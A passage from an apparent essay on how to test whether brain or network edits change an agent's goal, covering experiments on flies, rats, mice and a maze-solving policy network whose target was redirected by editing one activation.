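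The main comparison used only 14 trials from five flies for the compass cells and 17 trials from seven flies for FC2. The researchers kept only clear recordings in which the fly had been walking straight and then returned to within 30° of its earlier heading, which left 7% of all trials. Requiring a return makes sense because a fly that wanders off after the jump may have changed its goal, but it also means FC2 activity might look stable only in the selected trials. When the researchers dropped the requirements for straight walking and a return, they could use 59% of trials, and the results were generally the same.

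Green and colleagues had already done the reverse experiment, changing the compass and leaving the fly's surroundings alone. They stimulated EPG neurons so that the patch of activity briefly moved round the ring. The flies slowed down and turned by an amount that matched the rotation, which brought the compass back toward its earlier reading. Nothing external had turned the flies, so they were correcting an error that existed only in their own estimate of their heading.

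### Moving the goal

To change the goal itself, Mussells Pires and colleagues bred flies whose FC2 neurons carried a light-sensitive channel, and aimed a laser at one of two spots in the fan-shaped body. The spots were about half the fan-shaped body's width apart, so if FC2 activity sets the goal, switching between them should reverse the fly's direction. They stimulated one spot for 30 seconds, paused for a minute, then switched to the other, continuing until they had stimulated each spot five times.

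The 16 flies tended to settle on one heading for each spot, and the two headings differed by 166° on average. The researchers had expected about 173°, based on the exact positions of the spots. Ten control flies without the channel received the same laser light, and their headings during the two kinds of trial overlapped much more.

Each fly has its own match between brain positions and the bar, so stimulating the same spot sent different flies in different directions. The experimenters therefore could not predict the compass direction an untested fly would take, but they could predict the angle between the headings produced by stimulating two different spots. Once they had seen where a fly went for one spot, they could work out where it should go for the other. This still counts as predicting an edited target, though only relative to the fly's other heading.

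A fly might reach such a heading merely because it was pushed left or right. The same researchers produced this kind of push by stimulating PFL3 neurons on one side of the steering region for two seconds, and the flies turned toward that side in all but 8% of trials. This edit specifies a turn rather than a heading, so a fly under a constant push to the left should keep circling. In the FC2 experiment, the flies turned and then settled. They also took longer to arrive when they started further from the predicted heading, as expected of an agent that turns until it reaches a target. The experiment therefore includes one part of a full test, equifinality from different starting headings.

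### A false belief or a new goal

These experiments can separate a belief edit from a goal edit, which changes what the agent pursues. Rotating the compass changes the direction the fly takes itself to be facing, while moving the FC2 patch changes the direction it is trying to face.

The same rotation makes a fly turn in opposite directions depending on whether it changes the fly's compass or its goal. Suppose a fly is walking north and its goal is north. If an edit rotates its compass 90° clockwise, its brain registers east, so the fly turns left until the compass reads north again and ends up walking west. If the edit instead rotates the goal 90° clockwise, the fly turns right and walks east.

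An observer who sees only a right turn cannot tell which edit caused it, because moving the goal clockwise and moving the compass anticlockwise both send the fly east. But the two edits leave the compass patch in the fly's brain in different places. After the compass edit, the fly's turn brings the patch back to where it was before the edit. After the goal edit, the patch settles in a new place, because the fly is facing a new way and its estimate of its heading is correct.

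The two edits also differ in what should happen when visual information corrects the compass. A fly with a false heading should notice that it is off course and turn north again, while a fly with a new goal should continue as before. This difference appears only if the compass is free to recover. If an edit held the compass 90° anticlockwise of the truth for the whole trial, the fly would keep walking east and would turn back to east if knocked off course, just as if east were its goal. A persistence test can therefore rule out a fixed push to one side but not, by itself, a steady belief edit.

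The effect of FC2 stimulation is much better explained by a change to the goal than by a change to the compass. FC2 activity normally stays put when the compass moves, as expected of a goal signal but not a heading signal. FC2 cells also receive their inputs and send their outputs within the fan-shaped body, where PFL3 cells pick up the goal. A more direct check would be to see whether the patch of activity in the compass cells settles in the new place during stimulation, but in this experiment the researchers imaged only the FC2 cells they were stimulating.

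### The missing push

Mussells Pires and colleagues made the bar jump in flies with unedited goals and stimulated FC2 neurons in flies that controlled the bar throughout, but they did not knock a fly off course during stimulation. A full persistence test would combine the two, for instance by moving the bar 90° ten seconds into a stimulation and checking whether the fly returns to the edited heading.

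In the PFL3 model, the turn depends only on the fly's present heading and its goal, so a fly that has just been pushed 90° off course is in the same position as one that starts a trial 90° away. If the model is right, the different starting headings already supply most of the evidence that pushing the fly off course would provide. But other factors affect a real fly. It often slows down after a jump, and flies that were standing still before stimulation were slower or less likely to reach the predicted heading. Pushing the fly off course would also show whether it turns to the new heading once and then just walks straight. I expect the flies to pass this test, but the existing trials don't establish that they would.

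The same paper comes closer to a full persistence test with a goal that the experimenters chose. They blew air at a fly from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned to face the wind. Then they stopped the air and moved the bar by 180°, so that a fly that just kept walking would go the wrong way. Flies typically turned back toward where the wind had come from, and some did so for all six directions tested. This shows persistence toward a chosen heading, but the experimenters set that heading with an external cue, not an internal edit.

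With their compass neurons silenced, the flies still faced the wind while it blew, but no longer returned to its direction after it stopped. A fly can face a wind it feels by turning toward the side the air hits. *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* points out that chains of such reflexes may be enough to reach a goal while the cues last, but that reaching a remembered goal needs some stored representation.

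It is also unclear whether FC2 stimulation changed anything the fly stores. The weaker laser light used for imaging seems to have weakly activated FC2 neurons between trials, so the researchers did not analyse the flies' behaviour after stimulation stopped. In unedited flies, FC2 activity sometimes drifted while the longer-term goal appeared to stay the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Mussells Pires, Abbott and Maimon (2022) suggested that FC2 activity is best seen as a "conduit" between long-term goals and steering. The laser may therefore have overridden the fly's stored goal for 30 seconds without replacing it.

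### Why holding a heading is not a detour

Even if a fly pushed off its heading during stimulation turned back to it, that would show persistence, not plasticity. The fly only has to turn until the error disappears, and it can do so by the same means as before. The virtual world has no walls, so the fly never has to find another route.

If a wall blocked its path, however, the fly would have to walk east or west for a while to get further north, and its heading error would grow. The PFL3 circuit on its own would keep turning the fly back toward the wall, like the torpedo at the breakwater. To get around it, the fly would need another ability, such as following the wall or temporarily suspending its goal.

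A place would be a better target than a direction because a fly can arrive at a place. Mussells Pires and colleagues speculate that the same circuit also steers insects toward particular locations, but their tasks only required a fly to choose which way to walk, not how far.

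## Rats with a silenced or stimulated brain region

A rat in a maze can reach a place, unlike a fly on a ball, so an experimenter can ask whether the rat was heading for that place or only repeating a movement that used to take it there.

### Going to a place or repeating a turn

A cross-maze has four arms that meet in the middle. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm and always finds food at the end of the west arm. After enough trials, it reliably turns left at the centre. It may have learned where the food is, or it may only have learned to turn left, and more trials from the south can't distinguish the two.

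On a probe trial, the experimenter starts the rat from the north arm, so west is now on its right. A rat returning to the place where it found food turns right into the west arm, while a rat repeating its old movement turns left into the east arm. The probe tests for equifinality because the rat must make a different turn to reach the same place from the new start.

The probe came out of an argument about what animals learn. Edward Thorndike, and later Clark Hull, held that reward strengthens links between stimuli and responses. Edward Tolman thought that animals form expectations about what leads to a goal, along with a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. According to Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Tolman and his colleagues showed in the 1940s that rats trained from one start could go to the right place from another. Other experimenters then found rats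 that instead repeated the turn they had learned in training. In a 1957 review, Frank Restle attributed much of the disagreement between these probe results to what the rats could see around the maze. Rats tended to go to the place when they could see plenty of distant landmarks, and to repeat the turn when there was little to see.

### Silencing one region at a time

In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) combined the probe with an internal edit. They trained rats from a single start box four times a day for 14 days, and gave one probe trial on Day 8, after 28 training runs, and another on Day 16, after 56.

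Three minutes before each probe, the researchers injected either salt water or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that briefly stops neurons from working. Some rats received the injection in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory for places, and others in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits.

| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water in either region | Went to the food's place | Repeated the turn |
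| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the food's place | Went to the food's place |

After a week of practice, the rats given salt water went to the same place, but after two weeks they repeated the same turn instead. Silencing the hippocampus abolished only the early preference for the place, and silencing the caudate nucleus abolished only the later habit of turning.

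The most informative result is in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. By Day 16, rats with a working caudate nucleus repeated the turn, but rats with the same training went to the food's place when lidocaine silenced the caudate nucleus. They still remembered the place, although that memory normally no longer controlled what they did. An animal that fails a probe may therefore still have the information it needed to pass.

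On Day 8, the rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no preference between the two arms. They did not fall back on the turn, presumably because they had not yet formed much of a habit. This creates a different scoring problem, because a rat with no preference still enters the food arm about half the time. If a rat heading for the place always enters that arm, one correct choice has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.5 = 2 in favour of the place over no preference. Ten different rats that all choose correctly would give a ratio of about 1,000. Each rat had only one probe on each day, so the evidence has to come from groups.

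Packard and McGaugh's edit changed how the rats chose their path. It was not retargeting, because the lidocaine did not give any rat a new place to seek. A rat that repeated its turn may have wanted the food just as much as one that went to the arm where it had found food before. The researchers changed the start and compared edited rats with unedited ones, but they did not edit the target or close a familiar route to see whether the rats would find another.

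If an experimenter could make a rat seek the east arm, a probe from a new start would test that change much better on Day 8 than on Day 16. After two weeks of training, even unedited rats fail to reach their real target from the opposite start, so an edited rat's failure to reach the east arm would be weak evidence that the edit had not changed its goal.

*Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes a later experiment in which Packard injected rats with glutamate, which excites neurons, after training sessions early in the course. Rats that received it in the hippocampus mostly went to the place on both the early and late probes, while those that received it in the caudate nucleus mostly repeated the turn on both. Lidocaine had controlled which memory a rat could use during one trial, whereas glutamate seems to have affected how strongly the rat stored each memory. The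 food stayed where it was, and neither drug gave the rats anything else to look for.

### Does stimulation make a rat hungry?

Electrically stimulating the hypothalamus comes closer to giving an animal a new goal. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature. When researchers pass a weak current through an electrode in its outer part, a rat that has just eaten its fill may start eating again, and it may stop when the current stops.

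Such a rat may be hungry, or the current could just be triggering the movements of eating, as the sight of a fly triggered misdirected strikes in Sperry's frogs. A hungry animal will not only eat but also do other things to get food, including things it has never done before.

By the 1960s, researchers knew that stimulation could make a full rat perform a response that it had learned, while hungry, as a way to get food. This helps to rule out the possibility that stimulation only triggers a chewing reflex, but it might still be triggering an old habit. In 1965, Coons, Levak and Miller therefore tested whether stimulated rats would learn a new response, and found that stimulation motivated them to learn to press a bar for food.

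They also reasoned that once a rat has learned one response and strongly prefers it, the experimenter can stop rewarding that response and deliver the food for a different one. If the stimulation works like hunger, the rat should give up the first response and learn the second. If the current merely triggers a practised movement, the rat should continue with the first. This tests plasticity, and the second response corresponds to the open route in a detour test.

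*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* reported in 1962 that every rat that ate when stimulated would also readily work to stimulate itself. The current was rewarding, and these experiments could not produce the eating without the reward. A rat might therefore repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the current came on, regardless of where the food came from. Moving the food to a different response also helps with this problem, because a rat that was only repeating a rewarded action would have no reason to switch.

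The current's rewarding effect is also hard to reconcile with the hunger explanation. Miller was a leading supporter of the theory that reward consists in relief from a drive such as hunger. Under that theory, it is unclear why a rat would work to switch on a current that made it hungry.

Coons and Cruce (1968), in *Lateral Hypothalamus*, found that with currents just above the level needed to produce eating, rats pressed a bar to stimulate themselves only when food was near the bar. With stronger currents, they kept pressing even without food. Coons and Cruce suggested that a stronger current might spread to neurons that normally signal the satisfaction of eating, so that the rat got the drive to eat and its reward together.

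The result with weak currents fits hunger fairly well, since an appetite is pleasant mainly when there is something to eat. It would also fit a less specific urge that had become attached to eating. Replacing the food near the bar with water or a block of wood could distinguish the two. If the rats pressed for the current just as readily, its effect would be hard to describe as hunger.

### Taking the food away

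Researchers had reported that stimulating the hypothalamus could produce eating, drinking or gnawing, and had attributed each behaviour to its own specific circuit. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski took the food away and continued the stimulation. In *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968), they reported that a rat that had consistently shown one of these behaviours could come to show a different one just as consistently. They concluded that learning plays a part in connecting the stimulation with a particular behaviour.

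If a stimulated rat eats when it has food, but comes to drink or gnaw under the same stimulation when the food is removed, then its eating depended partly on what was in the cage. The stimulation may have caused a general arousal that leads the rat to do whatever the cage allows, so eating under stimulation is weak evidence that the stimulation made the rat hungry.

Someone who thinks the stimulation makes the rat hungry could explain the drinking and gnawing in two ways. A hungry rat may drink or gnaw simply because it has nothing to eat. Or the current may reach several sets of neurons at once and make the rat both hungry and thirsty, with the thirst showing only once the food has gone. The second explanation is hard to rule out from behaviour alone, because a metal electrode excites whatever lies near its tip. But it concedes that the experimenter was wrong about what the edit did, since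 it produced thirst as well as hunger.

In *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation*, Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970) argued that functions are much less neatly localised in the hypothalamus than most researchers assumed. They also described how the states in which stimulated animals eat and drink differ significantly from natural hunger and thirst.

These findings don't really contradict the bar-pressing experiment. Coons, Levak and Miller kept food as the reward and tested whether rats would learn a way to get it. Valenstein and colleagues removed the food and tested whether the rats would accept a substitute. A rat with a strong but general urge to use its mouth might easily pass the first test, because pressing the bar would give it food to bite, but it would fail the second because it would accept wood instead.

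An ordinary detour test has the same weakness. It leaves the edit's target in place, so finding another route to it does not show that the agent wanted that target in particular. Blocking all access to the target while leaving other things within reach can show that the edit was less specific than it looked. An agent with the intended goal should keep looking for the target, or at least take up a substitute less readily than it took up the original.

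Completely general arousal, the other extreme, also fails by itself to explain why a rat would learn the particular response that brings food. An explanation between hunger and general arousal is something like an urge to perform one of a few well-practised acts, where performing the act is itself rewarding. A rat with this urge would work for food because food lets it eat, and it could learn to drink instead. The evidence from the 1960s seems to fit this explanation better than either extreme, although it can't settle the matter.

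### Mice that follow a ball

Researchers can now use light to stimulate chosen types of neuron, much as Mussells Pires and colleagues did with the goal neurons in flies. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2018), in *Medial preoptic circuit induces hunting-like actions to target objects and prey*, stimulated neurons that send signals from the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, to the ventral periaqueductal gray, in the midbrain. While the light was on, mice eagerly handled objects, chased moving ones and, when given a cricket, hunted it down and killed it.

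The researchers then mounted an object on each mouse's head, in front of its eyes, and led the mouse along specified routes by controlling the object and the timing of the light stimulation. *Medial Preoptic Area Induces Hunting-like Behaviors to Target Objects and Prey* (Kim, 2018) reports that the mice followed a programmed route through a complex maze while avoiding obstacles. ZME Science mentions a narrow bridge over water and bumps in the path, with food, water and a female in heat along the way.

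The mice crossed obstacles, which shows that the pursuit was strong enough to outweigh their usual caution and several normal attractions. They also had to place their feet to suit the ground, so the light cannot have been driving a fixed pattern of steps.

But these obstacles did not test whether a mouse could find another route to its target. The ball hung from the mouse's head, so it stayed the same distance ahead however far the mouse walked, and no wall ever came between them. When the route turned a corner, the experimenters moved the ball and the mouse turned to follow it, so only the experimenters needed to know the way through the maze.

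The mouse was following the ball. Someone who watched a film of the maze from above, with the ball too small to see, might well think that the mouse was trying to reach the exit, because it went round corners, ignored food and kept going until it got there. The experimenters could show the mistake by blocking a corridor and leaving the programme for the ball unchanged. The mouse would then have no reason to take another corridor to the exit.

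The object was a better candidate for the mouse's target. Park and colleagues found that the stimulation produced these actions only when the object was within the part of the visual field that both eyes can see, and that the light did not make mice run forward when they had no visible target. The same finding suggests that a mouse might not keep pursuing the object through a real detour. If the mouse were inside a U-shaped glass barrier that opened away from a ball, it would have to turn its back on the ball to reach it. The ball would then leave its field of view, and the stimulation should stop driving the chase unless the mouse remembered what it was chasing. Leading a mouse with a ball that is always in front of its face cannot test this.

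Kim also reports that stimulated mice jumped at objects hanging in the air. This is closer to plasticity, because the mice jumped when walking would not have reached the object. But they jumped straight toward it, while James's frog had to move away from its goal to reach it.

### How specific is the pursuit?

The old question about hunger and arousal also applies to these mice. They bite balls and blocks as well as crickets, so food is not their only target. Discover's *With the Flip of a Switch, These Mice Attack* describes a similar result from another laboratory, where mice with stimulated hunting neurons attacked both sticks and prey.

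Tan, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Hypothalamus Calcium/Calmodulin-Dependent Protein Kinase II α Neurons Encode Novelty-Seeking Signals*, tried a wider range of targets. They used light to stimulate one type of neuron in the lateral hypothalamus, the same general area as in the rat experiments. Well-fed mice ate food pellets greedily, but they also carried off foam cubes and short sticks, hugged a ping-pong ball and tore up cotton. The stimulation removed their normal preference for edible objects. An experimenter who had offered only food would probably have reported that the stimulation made the mice hungry.

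General arousal does not explain the behavior either. When Tan and colleagues gave male mice both an object and a female in heat, the males normally spent most of their time courting. With the light on, their attention shifted strongly to the object. When the other animal was an aggressive male, they carried the object about and did not fight. General arousal should have increased courtship or fighting at least some of the time. The stimulation seems to have produced an urge toward things that a mouse can seize and bite, whether or not they are food.

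Tan and colleagues next produced a more specific effect by stimulating only the connections from these neurons to the ventral periaqueductal gray. When the whole group of neurons was stimulated, mice had followed a ping-pong ball moved along a path shaped like the letters C and L. With only the connections stimulated, mice rarely followed the ball but chased a piece of food along the same path. They wandered at random when the light went off.

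Tan and colleagues concluded that this narrower stimulation selectively produces a desire for food. The comparison between the ball and the food supports that conclusion only for chasing. In another trial, mice with the same connections stimulated tore a cotton ball to pieces, so their selectivity in chasing did not keep them from biting inedible objects.

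## A maze-solving network with one changed activation

An experimenter can change a single, known number in an artificial network, whereas light aimed at a mouse's hypothalamus drives many neurons at once, which makes it hard to say exactly what changed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a cartoon mouse through a maze. By overwriting one activation, they could often make the mouse walk to a place they had chosen. To their knowledge, nobody had pinpointed a goal representation inside a trained policy network before, so the study is the natural first case for artificial agents.

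### A mouse with two destinations

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network on 100,000 randomly generated mazes to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers intended. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. Before each move, it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns probabilities to stepping in each of the four directions and to staying put. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, and the episode ends with a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese.

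During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares in the top right corner. When experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed the turn leading to it and continued toward the corner. In some mazes, the mouse ended up at neither.

Mini and colleagues studied this choice at the decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. In 5,239 runs through mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the corner block, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or the decision square. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as walking distance, although only walking distance affects how soon the mouse can eat. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese, but in another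 it did not go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

The 71.4% is a rough baseline for the unedited network, but it averages over easy and hard locations. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy* (2023), an independent study of the same network, tested the mouse on 1,000 15×15 mazes with real cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in only 40% of them, and it hardly ever did on 25×25 mazes. Failing to send the mouse to the bottom right of a large maze is therefore very weak evidence against an edit.

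### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 grids called channels, each 16×16. Each channel works roughly like a map, because a position in the grid corresponds to a position in the picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which the positive values followed the cheese when they moved it. In channel 55, for instance, the activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere.

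To check whether the network uses these channels for the cheese's location, the researchers ran it on a second maze, recorded the eleven channels, and pasted those values into a run on the first maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, values from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should not affect the mouse's behavior, and values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese in its own maze had moved.

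Across 200 mazes, swapping in the channels' values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese's location. The swap may still have worked in the 60% of cases where a new cheese location didn't change the action, because that location may lie down the same branch as the old one, and the mouse may ignore distant cheese anyway.

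A second measure gave a less striking result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and got 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that first reported the work, describes these differences as somewhat weaker than expected and notes that the average gives a change at an unimportant square as much weight as a change at a fork.

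Both measures cover single moves, not whether the mouse reaches the location. When the researchers followed the mouse's full path in example mazes, it tended to walk to the swapped-in location if that was near the top right corner. If the location was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

### Setting one activation to 5.5

To send the mouse somewhere new, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the network finish its calculation as usual. They repeated this before every move, since the network has no memory. The activation's position in the channel determines the target, so an activation in the middle of the channel stands for the middle of the maze. The target is a small patch of the maze, because 16 positions have to cover 25 squares. The researchers had chosen the value 5.5 by hand, using one maze.

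In several of the examples shown, the mouse walked to the target and ignored the real cheese. This is a little surprising, because the edit left the rest of the channel unchanged, so the network had two places marked as cheese. In other mazes, the mouse ignored the edited target, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Even so, changing one number often redirected this network, whereas Arghal and colleagues could not change a language model's move by copying a whole layer.

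The researchers then measured the effect over whole mazes. They removed the cheese, took each open square in turn as the edited target, and calculated a score called the normalized path probability. To get it, one multiplies together the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path and takes the root that matches the number of moves. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

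Here n is the number of moves from the start to the target, and p₁ is the probability the network assigns to the correct first move. Taking the root keeps distant squares from scoring low just because they are distant. An agent that chose among the five actions at random would score 0.2 for every square.

On 13×13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all open squares when the researchers edited channel 55 alone. It rose to 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Scores were higher still when they moved the real cheese to the target and made no edit. The network must therefore also register the cheese in ways the edit did not affect.

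### What the path score hides

A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of success. If the mouse has a 0.7 chance of making the correct move at each of ten steps, its chance of walking the whole path without a deviation is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

The mouse can step backward and still reach the target later, so 2.8% is also not its chance of arriving eventually. In a bare corridor, for example, a mouse that steps backward whenever it does not step forward will still drift toward the target and get there after about 23 moves on average.

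The same score can also come from a mouse that nearly always goes to the wrong place. A mouse might make nine of the ten correct moves with probability 0.95 each, but take the correct branch at the tenth, a fork, only 5% of the time. Its score would be (0.95⁹ × 0.05)^(1/10), or about 0.71. Corridors make up much of a maze, and a network that follows them well will have high probabilities there regardless of what it does at the forks. The averages of 0.647 and 0.695 therefore do not show how often the edited mouse reached its target.

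Arrival rates would be easy to calculate. The network has no memory, so its move probabilities at each square are enough to calculate the chance of reaching the target within, say, 100 moves. One reader of the blog post suggested a similar calculation as a better way to measure the edits' effects.

Another reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. A team member's off-the-cuff estimate, the closest thing to an arrival rate, was 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, with about eleven activations changed. Even 14% might be respectable, since the unedited mouse seldom finds real cheese in the bottom right of a 25×25 maze.

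The edit was less effective for targets further from the path between the start and the top right corner. The unedited mouse already tends to walk along that path, so a high score for a target on it may have little to do with the edit. To account for this, Mini and colleagues divided the edited network's score for each square by the unedited network's score for the same square. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance from the path, so the edit made even distant squares more likely destinations. The best targets for a detour test would be squares off the usual path that the unedited mouse still reaches reliably when real cheese is there.

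### A place or a push

The maze's walls rule out the simplest reflexes. Agent A from the 5×5 grid, which always moves right, would get stuck at the first bend. To reach a target down a winding corridor, the mouse has to keep changing direction, and reaching the same grid position in another maze takes different turns. The edit contains no information about the walls, so the network must be combining the edited location with its input about the maze.

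But the edit may matter only at the forks, since the network follows corridors well without it. The mouse could reach many targets by taking whichever branch starts off toward the marked spot. This rule would fail wherever the correct branch first leads away, but the averages combine both kinds of fork and could hide those failures. The rule is plausible because straight-line distance also seems to influence the unedited mouse.

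Later parts of the network do contain something like a push in a fixed direction. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy* reports that a high total in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer usually means "go up". When the cheese was in its training position and the total was above 30, going up nearly always led to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was that high, the mouse still went up from decision squares about 95% of the time, and usually missed the cheese.

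Setting the whole channel to zero raised the share of mice that found cheese in the bottom right corner from 40% to 52%. The edit removed an influence that had interfered with the mouse's existing goal, rather than giving it a new one. A rise in arrivals after an edit is therefore not enough to show that the edit changed the agent's goal.

Alex Turner, who supervised the project by Mini and colleagues, tried an edit meant to draw the mouse more strongly to the top right corner. He ran the network on a maze and on a copy with an added corridor to the extreme corner, took the difference between the two sets of activations, and added it during later runs. In several mazes, a mouse that had stopped short of the corner now reached it.

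Turner also added the difference from one maze to runs in other mazes, with mixed results. In one case the mouse did not quite reach the corner, and he describes the effect as a "go up and then right" influence, which sounds like a push. When he added the difference from a tiny maze to a run in a large one, the mouse went to the middle. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, surrounded by walls, so the tiny maze's top right corner is close to the middle of the large maze. This second result fits an edit that marks a place much better than one that pushes the mouse up and right. Each result is a single example, and neither test included a detour.

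### Only one path to each square

The program that generates these mazes never makes a loop, so exactly one path connects any two squares. An experimenter therefore can't block the direct route to a target and leave a detour open. Walling up the path makes the target unreachable, so the mouse's failure to arrive would not show whether its goal had changed.

Mini and colleagues ran only part of a full test. They named the target in advance, compared the edited network with the unedited one, and varied the routes by using many different mazes. This gives some evidence of equifinality. They did not test plasticity, because they never set the mouse a detour within a maze. Their score also counts only moves along the direct path, so in a maze with two routes it would penalise a mouse for sensibly taking the other one.

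A proper detour test needs only a small change to the mazes. According to *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy*, every maze has the same layout of open squares (rooms) separated by squares that are either open or walled (doors). A 13×13 maze has 49 rooms and 84 doors. Connecting 49 rooms without making a loop takes exactly 48 open doors, so the other 36 are walled. Opening any one of those 36 creates a single loop, with two ways round it.

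The experimenter could use the extra door in the following way:

1. Choose a target off the mouse's usual path, and apply the edit to channel 55 with no cheese in the maze.
2. Open a door that gives the mouse a second, longer route to the target.
3. Let the mouse set off, then wall up a door on the part of the shorter route that the longer one avoids.
4. Keep the edit exactly as it was, and record whether the mouse arrives and how many moves it takes.

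After the third step, the maze again has no loops, like the mazes the network was trained on. The experimenter can also avoid creating a loop by opening one door and walling up another at the same time. The smallest mazes, for example, have four rooms around a central block, with one of the four doors walled up. When the bottom door is walled up, a mouse in the bottom left room has to go up and then right to reach the top right room. Moving the wall to the left door makes the mouse go right and then up instead. In a larger maze, the most informative change would force the mouse to walk away from the target at first.

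The unedited network's activations do respond to changes like this. The independent study compared two mazes that differed in the position of one wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in the first and right in the second. The total activation in channel 121, the "go up" channel, was about 37 in the first maze and about 2 in the second. Repeating the comparison with the cheese removed and channel 55 edited would be a small detour test.

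Moving a wall is safer than leaving a loop in place, because a network that is good at ordinary mazes can still fail on mazes with loops. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) examined a different maze-solver, DT-Net, and found that when it failed on mazes with loops, it left the loops in its solution. Dead-end filling, an old maze-solving method, makes the same mistake because it blocks off dead ends until only the solution remains, and a loop has no dead end to block. DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling in 98.8% of cases. If the mouse's network has a similar weakness, it might fail in a maze with a loop even when the cheese is real, so the experimenter would first have to measure how the unedited network performs there.

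Another option is to train a new network on mazes that contain obstacles. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a related game in which touching a dish ends the episode, so the best route to the cheese avoids the dish unless the cheese is on it. An experimenter could put a dish on the edited mouse's direct route. But if the cheese often lay on a dish during training, the mouse could well have learned to like dishes, which would make the dish a poor obstacle.

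### Does channel 55 hold a goal or a belief?

Even a mouse that passed every detour test might not have a new goal. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might encode where the mouse believes the cheese is. The channel changes when the cheese is moved, as it should if it encodes that belief. If the reader is right, setting an activation to +5.5 changes the mouse's belief about where the cheese is rather than its goal, like rotating a fly's compass.

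In one reply, the team argued that retargeting the agent's cheese-seeking includes changing where it thinks the cheese is. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse toward a place, which depends on where the cheese is if there is any. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into steps that do not look like motivation, so a channel that "just" records a location could still be part of a motivation.

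A second reply was that the channels differ. Channels 42 and 88 also track the cheese, but the team thought each channel starts a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 seemed to affect only certain parts of the maze. If the eleven channels were one shared record of the cheese's location, one might expect the rest of the network to use them all in the same way.

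The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but thought the distinction still mattered for control. In a more capable agent that makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to get a chosen behaviour by changing its beliefs. For example, it is hard to think of a false belief about where a ball is that would make an agent put all the red balls in a blue basket. The team agreed, and said they were more interested in how the network's motivations are built than in this kind of control.

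The reader seems to be right under the definitions used for the flies. In its first reply, the team widens "motivation" to include beliefs about the goal's location, which does not show that the edit changed what the mouse pursues. The mouse also sometimes ignores a location marked in channel 55, whether cheese or an edit put the mark there. If the channel signaled the place the mouse is currently trying to reach, the mouse should not ignore it so easily. But a record of where the cheese is could stay the same while the mouse heads for the corner.

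Another of the team's edits supports the same conclusion. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference at every later step. In most of 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese. The edited mouse often behaved exactly like an unedited mouse in a maze with no cheese, although the match was imperfect in a few mazes. The same subtraction also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. A general loss of interest in cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues concluded that the edit probably removes the network's ability to detect cheese at that location.

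A detour test, like a persistence test on a fly, could rule out that the edit merely pushes the mouse in one direction, but not that it gives the mouse a steady false belief about where the cheese is. The mouse's behavior at the target could provide more evidence. In the ordinary game, the episode ends when the mouse touches the cheese, so training never taught the network what to do next. After an edit, there is no cheese at the target to end the episode. The experimenter could compare the edited mouse with an unedited one that reaches a picture of cheese it cannot eat. If both stay put or both hover around the spot, the edit probably works like a false sighting of cheese. If the edited mouse walks over the target and on to the corner, the target was at most an intermediate stop.

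This comparison is limited because the experimenter reapplies the edit before every move and the mouse can never detect that the cheese is missing.

Another check would be to make the same edit at successive layers. One reader expected that hiding the cheese would work at any layer where the network is still interpreting the picture, and would stop working where it starts to plan its moves. If an edit after that point still sent the mouse to a chosen place while the cheese channels continued to mark the real cheese, it would be a much better candidate for a changed goal.

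### Other networks

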